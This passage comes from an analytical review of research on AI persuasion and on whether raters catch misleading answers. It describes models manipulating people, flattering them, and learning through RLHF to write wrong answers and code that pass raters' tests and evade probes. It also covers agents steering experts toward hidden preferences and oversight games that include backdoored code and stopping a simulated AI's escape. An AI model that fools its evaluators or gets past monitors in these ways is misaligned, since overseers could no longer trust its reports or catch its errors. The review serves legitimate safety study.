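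The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

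| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Lead of the models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from a pooled analysis of three experiments. The last comes from the second experiment alone, and the matching figure for the debaters before coaching is 6.0. For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the model would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the debaters' persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

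None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the models' average. This is a stronger finding than the averages alone, because a few excellent persuaders could have gone unnoticed in an average.

In the fourth experiment, participants got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence. This shows that persuasion affected behavior as well as survey answers. Linch thinks the researchers overstate the result, because people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is involved. That seems right for gifts large enough for the donor to miss the money.

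The effects also faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the three opinion experiments rated their views again. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Message length and speed

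The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. To see how much of the models' lead came from length and speed, the researchers added a version that wrote about 55 words and made people wait about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slower, shorter version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and across all conditions the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely. So the models probably won by supplying more material than a person can type, rather than through deep insight into the other person. The constrained model still tied with coached championship debaters, moving opinions by nearly 10 points.

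Someone who rates finished answers reads at their own pace, so the model's speed gives it no advantage, but the length of its answers still might. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much of the model's lead would remain if long messages arrived slowly. If most of it would, a rater with two answers on the screen is in roughly the same position as the participants, who met about 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. No one can check facts at that rate. A rater can slow down in principle, but not by much if they are paid and have a time limit.

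The participants' judgments of their conversation partners are even closer to ratings. Limiting the model to human length and speed lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each. Scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much. People could also barely tell which partners were misleading them. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the impression that the partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

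Knowing more about the issue gave participants some protection. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. A developer who hires better-informed raters should expect a similarly small improvement, unless the raters also have the time and tools to check the models' claims.

The more obvious remedy is for developers to cap the length of answers or compare only answers of similar length. Both methods would remove much of the advantage of length. But a cap would also cut short an honest answer that needs 300 words, and neither method would prevent a short false statement such as "the tests pass".

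### Tailoring to the individual

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization made models only slightly more persuasive, which may look like good news for evaluators. The researchers tried three methods. They put the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it in the model's prompt. They trained models on such data together with nine facts about the person, such as age and party. They also trained a reward model to pick replies using all of this information. The average gain was 0.43 points, about 5 percent of the effect without tailoring, and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

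Akbulut and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study by Matz and co-authors in which messages that a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They suggest that some of the conflict comes from different definitions of personalization. Knowing someone's personality is different from knowing which party they prefer. The small estimate from the 2025 experiments still deserves more weight for political arguments with strangers, because those experiments were far larger than most and tried several methods.

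Tailoring a message to its audience helps only if people differ in which messages persuade them. With political arguments they mostly don't, because a good fact moves most audiences in the same direction. Raters may differ much more in what they can check. The political experiments measured the gain from knowing what to tell a given person, while the gain in the earlier bluffing example came from knowing whom to bluff. A model could learn that a particular programmer never opens the test log even if it learned nothing useful about how to argue with that programmer.

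The experiments also don't measure persuasion over a long acquaintance. Participants talked with a stranger, usually for less than 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens within existing relationships, and that a model that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the audience already trusts. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. An assistant with a year of memory may itself have become familiar to its user. It would know far more about the user than nine demographic facts, and the user would know more about it too.

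How quickly the effects fade gives a rough idea of what an investment in influence might return. In the 2025 experiments, around 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If influence over a reviewer faded at that rate and the reviewer gave one rating a week, fading alone would act like γ = 0.81 in the earlier investment model. At a cost of 0.20, influence would then be worthwhile for an agent that gained 0.06 per rating, but never for one that gained 0.03. The experiments measured political opinions, which may be a poor guide to trust in an assistant, so this estimate shows only that the investment could be worthwhile or not.

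### Manipulative tactics and their effect

The experiments so far asked models to persuade, and the models mostly argued. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked specifically for manipulation. They ran nine experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, an investment choice and food supplements.

About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards and did not talk to a model. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest talked with a model that had the hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants stated their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as giving up part of their bonus for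 a cause.

To measure propensity, a second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of responses from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent from the model given only the hidden goal. The second figure is more interesting because the model's instructions in that case forbade deception. But researchers had still told that model to persuade someone, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a model would try to influence its own evaluator without such a goal in its prompt.

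Efficacy did not follow propensity in any steady way:

- **Public policy:** both versions of the model changed views more often than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two, although one used the tactics more than three times as often.
- **Investment:** the model that had instructions to manipulate more often strengthened a view that people already leaned towards. It was no better at reversing one.
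- **Supplements:** the same model reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the other version. The version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

The researchers report these effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups, so the figures can't be compared directly with the percentage points above. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the comparison for the other two topics is between instructions, not measured rates of manipulation.

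Results also differed by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. A developer who checks for manipulation only with raters from one country could easily miss a tactic that works on raters from another.

These results complicate monitoring for the risk by counting manipulative language. If fear appeals add little persuasion, training on approval should reinforce them only weakly, and a monitor might well detect fewer of them over time. In the political experiments, a dense stream of plausible claims, some of them false, does persuade people, but it isn't among the eight tactics.

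### Does it work outside the laboratory?

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion studies skip the hard part because they pay participants to read what the chatbot writes. He thinks persuading someone who listens is comparatively easy, getting their attention is difficult, and shifting a settled opinion is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and co-authors that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would pay $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with language models, compared with $100 with traditional methods. That saving of about a quarter to a half is real but unspectacular for a technology that can hold many conversations at once.

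Linch reaches a similar view using a broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships and capturing attention. His best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that current systems are more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher ranking, but he gives more weight to his impression that AI persuasion has had little visible effect in the world. That impression is weak evidence, since successful persuasion by a chatbot might leave few traces, but experiments on paid volunteers are also a narrow basis for judging real-world persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, which co-ran the 2025 and 2026 experiments, also calls the real-world impact uncertain.

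Trials closer to real decisions give mixed evidence. Before the 2024 American election, researchers assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favoring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political ad. Although the trial concerned a real election, the researchers still had to arrange the conversations between voters and chatbots.

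Researchers in Zurich tested GPT-4o on people who had not been recruited, by secretly running accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. By Linch's account, the model did better than about 98 percent of the forum's users. OpenAI's contractors, who had rated GPT-4o's written arguments on similar topics, had put it at about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied about themselves, in one case posing as a trauma counselor, which no ethics board would have allowed in a laboratory. Laboratory results can therefore also underestimate how persuasive a model is. But the people on that forum had asked to hear counterarguments, so the case doesn't refute Simon and only shows how persuasive a model can be once it has people's attention.

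The best reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections is that it is hard to get voters to read a chatbot's messages. This hardly applies to evaluators, because a paid rater must read the answer and a user has requested it. Persuasive effects also fade, but this protects evaluators less than voters, since a vote may come months after the conversation, while a thumbs-up comes within seconds.

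### From an opinion to a rating

Other differences make evaluators harder to sway than voters. A programmer can test code, whereas policy questions have no definitive answer to check against. Participants in the political experiments had little reason to look for errors, while paid raters are usually told to look for them. Most importantly, the models argued about taxes or immigration, not the quality of their own work. Someone who accepts a chatbot's claims about immigration may be far more suspicious when it praises its own code, as people tend to be with sellers.

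But even a small effect can matter in training. Suppose a rater scores two equally good answers from 0 to 100, and the difference between the scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the wording of one answer adds 4 points to its score, that answer wins about 56 percent of comparisons, or around 5,600 out of 10,000. One rater would never notice such a slight preference, but a model trained on the whole set would easily learn it.

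Political persuasion experiments only partly answer whether wording shifts ratings of actual work by a few points. The partner ratings show that people think a partner who fluently supplies factual claims has stronger arguments, whether or not the claims are true, and in at least one trial people rated misleading chatbots more highly. When a task has a right answer and raters have some means of finding it, how often this effect persists depends on how carefully they check.

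## Experiments on whether raters notice misleading answers

To measure how often raters miss errors, researchers have to give them questions with known answers and count the wrong answers the raters accept. Only a few teams have done this, mostly with models that are now at least two years old, and the best-known result is disputed.

### Liking an answer and believing it

Early evidence came from existing human preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and looked for its source in this data. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

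A rater who picks the flattering answer may have missed the error, or may have seen it and cared more about the tone, so the preference doesn't show that the answer fooled them. More time and better tools would help in the first case, and clearer instructions in the second. According to a later paper by Wen and co-authors, the researchers explicitly told the model to deceive people in the part of the study that involved human subjects, so that part shows what a model can do on request but gives little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

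Later work has also narrowed the original finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a re-test on three public datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preference data therefore probably teach some sycophancy, but in particular cases, such as topics where raters share the user's mistake.

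### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model that refuses to answer cannot mislead its rater. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The study sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals, evasions and text that did not address the question.

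Larger models with more training after the initial stage got more questions right. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models got more of the hard questions wrong than the easy ones, but they did not avoid hard questions much more often.

Raters may accept more wrong answers from a newer model even if they are as careful as before. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. If raters accept 40 percent of wrong answers from either model, the number of accepted errors rises from 8 to 14. People would end up with more false beliefs, even though the successor is more accurate by the usual measure and its errors are no more convincing.

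Zhou and colleagues asked participants to label model outputs as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or to say they were unsure. Easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty were the only questions on which participants accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the researchers to call the model safe to use. Both are easy to verify, since anyone can see whether "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq". On other tasks, participants could tell which questions were hard but did not reject more answers to them.

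This is good evidence that human checking does not make up for a model's errors, but weaker evidence that checking gets worse as models improve. The human study relates missed errors to question difficulty. Most participants were not experts, and the researchers left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and companies have since replaced all of those models.

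The study also included nine pairs of models that had the same initial training but differed in what came after it. The versions with further training avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. In six of the pairs, the further training was practice on many tasks with written instructions and involved no human ratings. Training a model to follow instructions can apparently replace refusals with errors even if nobody rewards it for pleasing a rater. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers should reward the right amount of avoidance, which in the earlier bluffing model would mean giving more credit for admitting failure.

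### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They trained each of two small models with RLHF, then had people judge answers from before and after that training without knowing which were which.

The reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. The 35 raters were native English speakers, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and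 run the program, and a confident correct judgment paid $9.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The rule agreed with human judgments almost as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

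After RLHF, raters approved more answers in all three settings, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The table gives raters' overall error rate and false positive rate before and after training.

| Setting | Wrong judgments | False positive rate | Rise in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 points |
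| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1 percent and 18.3 percent reported in the paper's abstract are actually percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 59 percent more wrong answers in the first reading setting and 62 percent more wrong programs.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This strengthens the design because a model that improves fails fewer easy questions, which alone would make its remaining errors harder to spot. The raters also did not put in less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

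Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and sounded more authoritative. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

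In programming, raters tended to find errors by running a few tests or scanning the code for common mistakes. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer common mistakes and were harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 27 percent of the benchmark's full set, while the original model's program passed 58 percent of the full set.

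An automated detector did no better. Earlier researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it separated good programs from bad almost perfectly. On the RLHF model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it. Detectors that work on deliberately planted deception may therefore be of little use for finding errors that became convincing through training.

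### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and concluded that much of the effect may come from flaws in the training setup. Carroll also co-wrote the paper on the booking-assistant experiments. The three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this setup provides little evidence about how often standard training on annotator feedback makes models mislead people.

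Chandna and colleagues found two main problems in the reading task. First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument from the model in training, without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Second, the model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of the story because the code cut off the rest. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and about 88 percent did not. For most questions, therefore, the model could only guess and then defend its guess.

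When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same answer, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

The team then repaired the setup that used the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 because the original model could not take in texts that long. They also asked the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from below 50 percent to more than 70 percent, while in the original setup it had stayed at about 50 percent, the level of chance.

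The team did not repeat the human study on the corrected run, so it is unknown whether people would catch the remaining errors. Raters could be worse at spotting wrong answers and still accept fewer of them. Before training, Wen and colleagues' raters accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers, or about 23 per 100 answers if half of all answers were wrong. At the corrected run's 72 percent accuracy, raters would have to accept 83 percent of the wrong answers to reach the same number. If they accepted 70 percent, as in the original experiment, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100, compared with the roughly 35 implied by the original result.

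In another test, the team kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy barely rose above chance, which shows that the full story made a large difference. But the pattern they were looking for, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. Either the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, and the team did not have the computing budget to find out which. The pattern is also a poor test of whether raters would be misled, since a model that stays at 50 percent accuracy could still raise the false positive rate by getting better at arguing.

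Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. The story was also missing in the reading task with the specific reward model, and they see no reason why that setting would be unaffected. The programming task is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore stronger, although only ten people judged the programs.

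In their reply, the original researchers stood by their claim. They had neither told the model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving, and they regard flaws in the reward as the point of the experiment, since human supervision is flawed too. They argued that raters with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that does not see the article is a fair stand-in for them. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and cut them short in the same way.

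The reply is somewhat convincing about raters. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes could read about a fifth of it, though searching for the relevant part would help. The reply is less convincing about the model in training, because raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from it. In ordinary use, an assistant asked to summarize a contract normally has the contract. The paper also did not mention that the stories were cut, so readers could not judge how typical the setup was.

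The experiment and its reanalysis suggest a narrower conclusion than the original title. Training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing when the model has no practical way to get the answer right and the evaluator cannot check it. If the model can learn the correct answer and the reward reflects it, being right seems to be the easier way to earn approval. The narrow case still matters because a coding agent working on a task beyond its ability, for a programmer who reads only the final report, is in much the same position as a model that has seen a tenth of the story.

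### Professional analysts and a hidden preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts spent about an hour on a realistic statistical analysis, using the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They had to estimate whether an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative worked and recommend whether to expand it.

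The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the analysts did not know this. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its option, to leave the data alone, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

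Analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This is the rate one would see if the agent had determined 72 of every 100 choices and the analysts had made the other 28 on their own, matching the agent in half of them. When the agent argued against a side that analysts had already taken, they changed their minds in 60 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them, according to the Mediafax report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin estimate the difference at 53 percentage points in the underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

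When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who didn't mention the agent may still have noticed its influence, since a person asked to defend a statistical method will naturally give reasons for the method and leave out who suggested it. But a developer who relied on such accounts to measure an agent's influence on its reviewers would badly underestimate it.

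The trial does not measure missed errors, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was no mistake. An analyst with no strong view also loses little by accepting a good argument. The agent had a smaller influence on the final recommendation, an estimated 17 points, which the main analysis could not clearly distinguish from chance. That recommendation depended more on the numbers, although the agent had influenced how the analysts produced them. The researchers' four coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the analysts' recommendations to expand or end the program, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

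The size of the effect calls for caution because Anthropic's agents argued for their options harder than an assistant normally would. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Working with the agent may also have improved the analysis. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without AI, though those 11 had less experience on average.

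The result still matters for evaluator manipulation because an agent can influence how people measure its work without saying anything false. Suppose the web shop's assistant has to show that its fix worked. It could count duplicate charges in the database or customer complaints, and it might make a sensible case for complaints. Because complaints arrive late, the fix would look better than it is. If training rewards the assistant for apparent success, it could make such arguments more often, and the programmer would probably remember the choice of measure as their own.

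A separate set of experiments did use questions with right answers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave deliberately wrong AI suggestions to 3,132 people, who always had the option of saying they didn't know. People chose that option much less often when they had the suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made only a small difference. Suggestions that are always wrong will lower accuracy, but the rise in confidence is more worrying because someone who feels sure has little reason to check.

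### Harder tasks, more fluent errors or training for approval

Raters may miss more errors from newer models for three reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. First, people give better models harder tasks, which are harder to check no matter who does them. Second, more capable models write more fluently and reason more consistently, so their mistakes look more like correct work, regardless of what their training rewarded. Third, training on approval may select for errors that raters accept. If harder tasks are the cause, raters need more time or AI help. If training is the cause, the developer has to change the reward, because giving raters more time or help may only lead training to select for the errors they still miss.

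False positive rates alone cannot show whether a model's errors have become more convincing or whether a larger share of them are now on hard questions. As an invented example, suppose raters always accept 30 percent of wrong answers to easy questions and 60 percent of wrong answers to hard ones. An old model gets 100 easy and 80 hard questions wrong, and raters accept 78 of the 180 errors, or 43 percent. Its successor gets 10 easy and 60 hard questions wrong, and raters accept 39 of the 70 errors, or 56 percent. The false positive rate has risen although no error has become more convincing, and the number of accepted errors has halved.

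The remedy is to change one thing at a time and have raters judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One model on easy and on hard tasks | Harder tasks |
| A weaker and a stronger model on the same tasks, both trained on verified correctness | More fluent errors |
| Two copies of one model on the same tasks, one trained on approval and one on verified correctness | Training for approval |

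Two studies have already carried out parts of this design. Zhou and colleagues graded their questions by difficulty and found that raters did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, which supports the explanation based on task difficulty. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of training. They trained another version of their models by rewarding actual correctness, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This would be strong evidence, but the reward model in the reading task had not seen the story, so the two versions differed both in what the reward measured and in whether it contained any information about the truth. A fair test would give the reward model all the information a careful rater could use.

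None of these studies tested the fluency explanation separately. The persuasion experiments make it plausible, since stronger models made more claims than people could check. But a stronger model might also express more doubt when it is wrong, which would make its errors easier to catch.

Testing whether the risk grows with capability means combining the last two comparisons, to see whether training on approval raises the false positive rate more for a stronger model than for a weaker one. That requires four groups of answers, from a weaker and a stronger model with each kind of training. A standard calculation suggests that an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between the two effects would require about 780 judgments of wrong answers in each group. Raters would also need to see correct answers, or they could simply reject everything. With equal numbers of each,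 the total is about 6,240 judgments, or roughly 1,040 hours at ten minutes apiece, about seven times the 150 hours of Wen and colleagues' study. At that study's top rate of $9 per judgment, the raters would cost about $56,000. That is a small sum for a company that trains such models, and it could repeat the test with each new one.

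## Experiments on assisted evaluation

The raters who accepted wrong answers in the experiments by Zhou and Wen worked without AI help. Developers can provide that help, and the progress that makes a system more persuasive also produces better tools for checking it. In the bluffing model, the risk depends on the gap between the system and the assisted evaluator. That gap could stay the same or shrink even as the system becomes more skilled. This is the main counterargument to the claim that the risk grows with capability, but it holds only if the assistance keeps pace with the system and people judge better when they have it.

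### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the gap. They treat oversight as a game between a system that tries to get something past its overseer and an overseer, usually a weaker model, that tries to stop it. They had many models play each other in both roles, and used the results to give each model an Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the gap, which is the system's rating minus the overseer's:

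overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is rated 200 points lower, it wins 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 24 percent of the time. If it is rated 400 points lower, it wins 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 percent of the time.

These ratings measure skill in one game. To connect them with general ability, the researchers propose a line with a plateau at each end. Below some minimum ability, a model cannot play at all, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above some maximum, it already plays as well as anyone can, like an adult at tic-tac-toe. In between, the slope is the number of points of skill that each extra point of general ability adds. Results from a simple counting game, in which models wrote programs that played each other, roughly followed this pattern.

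Equal gains in general ability don't guarantee a constant risk, because the slopes determine how much skill each side gains from them. Suppose each point of general ability adds 1 point to the system's skill and 0.5 to the overseer's. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the gap widens by 200, and an overseer that used to win half the time now wins 24 percent. If the slopes are swapped, it wins 76 percent.

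The researchers also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and smaller steps help only when the game already favors the overseer. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and both slopes are 1. If the game is even between equally able players, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 percent of the time, or about 6 percent together. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able system, a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time and two steps together succeed 58 percent of the time.

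The table gives the estimated success of nested oversight at a general gap of 400 in four games, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | System | 10.0% |
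| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks about four times as safe as the other games largely because a judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. At this gap, the judge is right only 1.7 percentage points more often than a coin flip, so rewards based on its verdicts would teach a system very little about the truth.

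The slopes for debate are more encouraging. More able judges did better, and more able debaters did not mislead judges more often. Backdoor code has the most worrying slopes, but more able systems won mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Overseers were no worse at spotting the working backdoors of more able systems.

The success rates are rough. The researchers measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly measure how well models please people. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The researchers also told the models to act as adversaries, though they mention that training would produce more realistic ones. Every overseer was a model. Human raters' general ability doesn't rise with each new model release, so for them the argument depends entirely on the assistance.

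### When two models argue

Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, persuasive skill need not hurt the evaluator, because the debaters' equal skills cancel out and the one arguing for the truth has the advantage. Under the Elo formula, a 100-point advantage for that debater would lead the judge to the truth 64 percent of the time.

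The best-known evidence that persuasive skill can help evaluators comes from a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and co-authors, in which debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. But later that year, Zachary Kenton and co-authors gave judges the same information as the debaters and found smaller, inconsistent benefits. Part of the gain in Khan's experiments probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. A programmer who reads only a coding agent's final report also lacks evidence, so debate might help that programmer more than it would help a rater who can see the whole answer.

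Two later trials tested debate on people. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and chose little-known scientific and technical developments as topics. They divided 507 people among five conditions and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Both trials compared debate with a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

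| Trial | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Consulting a single adviser resembles ordinary rating, where the evaluator reads only the system's case for its own answer. In the COVID-19 trial, when people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent of their final answers were still right. Debate misled people less often, at least those with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with an adviser.

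These results support debate, but the baseline was weak because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A good model that gives its own best answer is right much more often, and neither trial shows that people judge better after a debate than after asking such a model. Accuracy of 57.6 percent on questions with two options is also not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

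A developer could get a more accurate signal by keeping only the judgments that people feel sure about. Among participants who read a debate on their own question, including those who later discussed it in groups, accuracy was 61 percent overall and 75 percent for those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. This filter discards 72 percent of the judgments. It might also stop working during training, because it would reward wrong answers that make people feel sure.

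### Critics and weaker judges

Debate trials with people are slow, so most experiments use a weaker model as the judge. The results depend heavily on which models take part. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent when they gave it no prior belief. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

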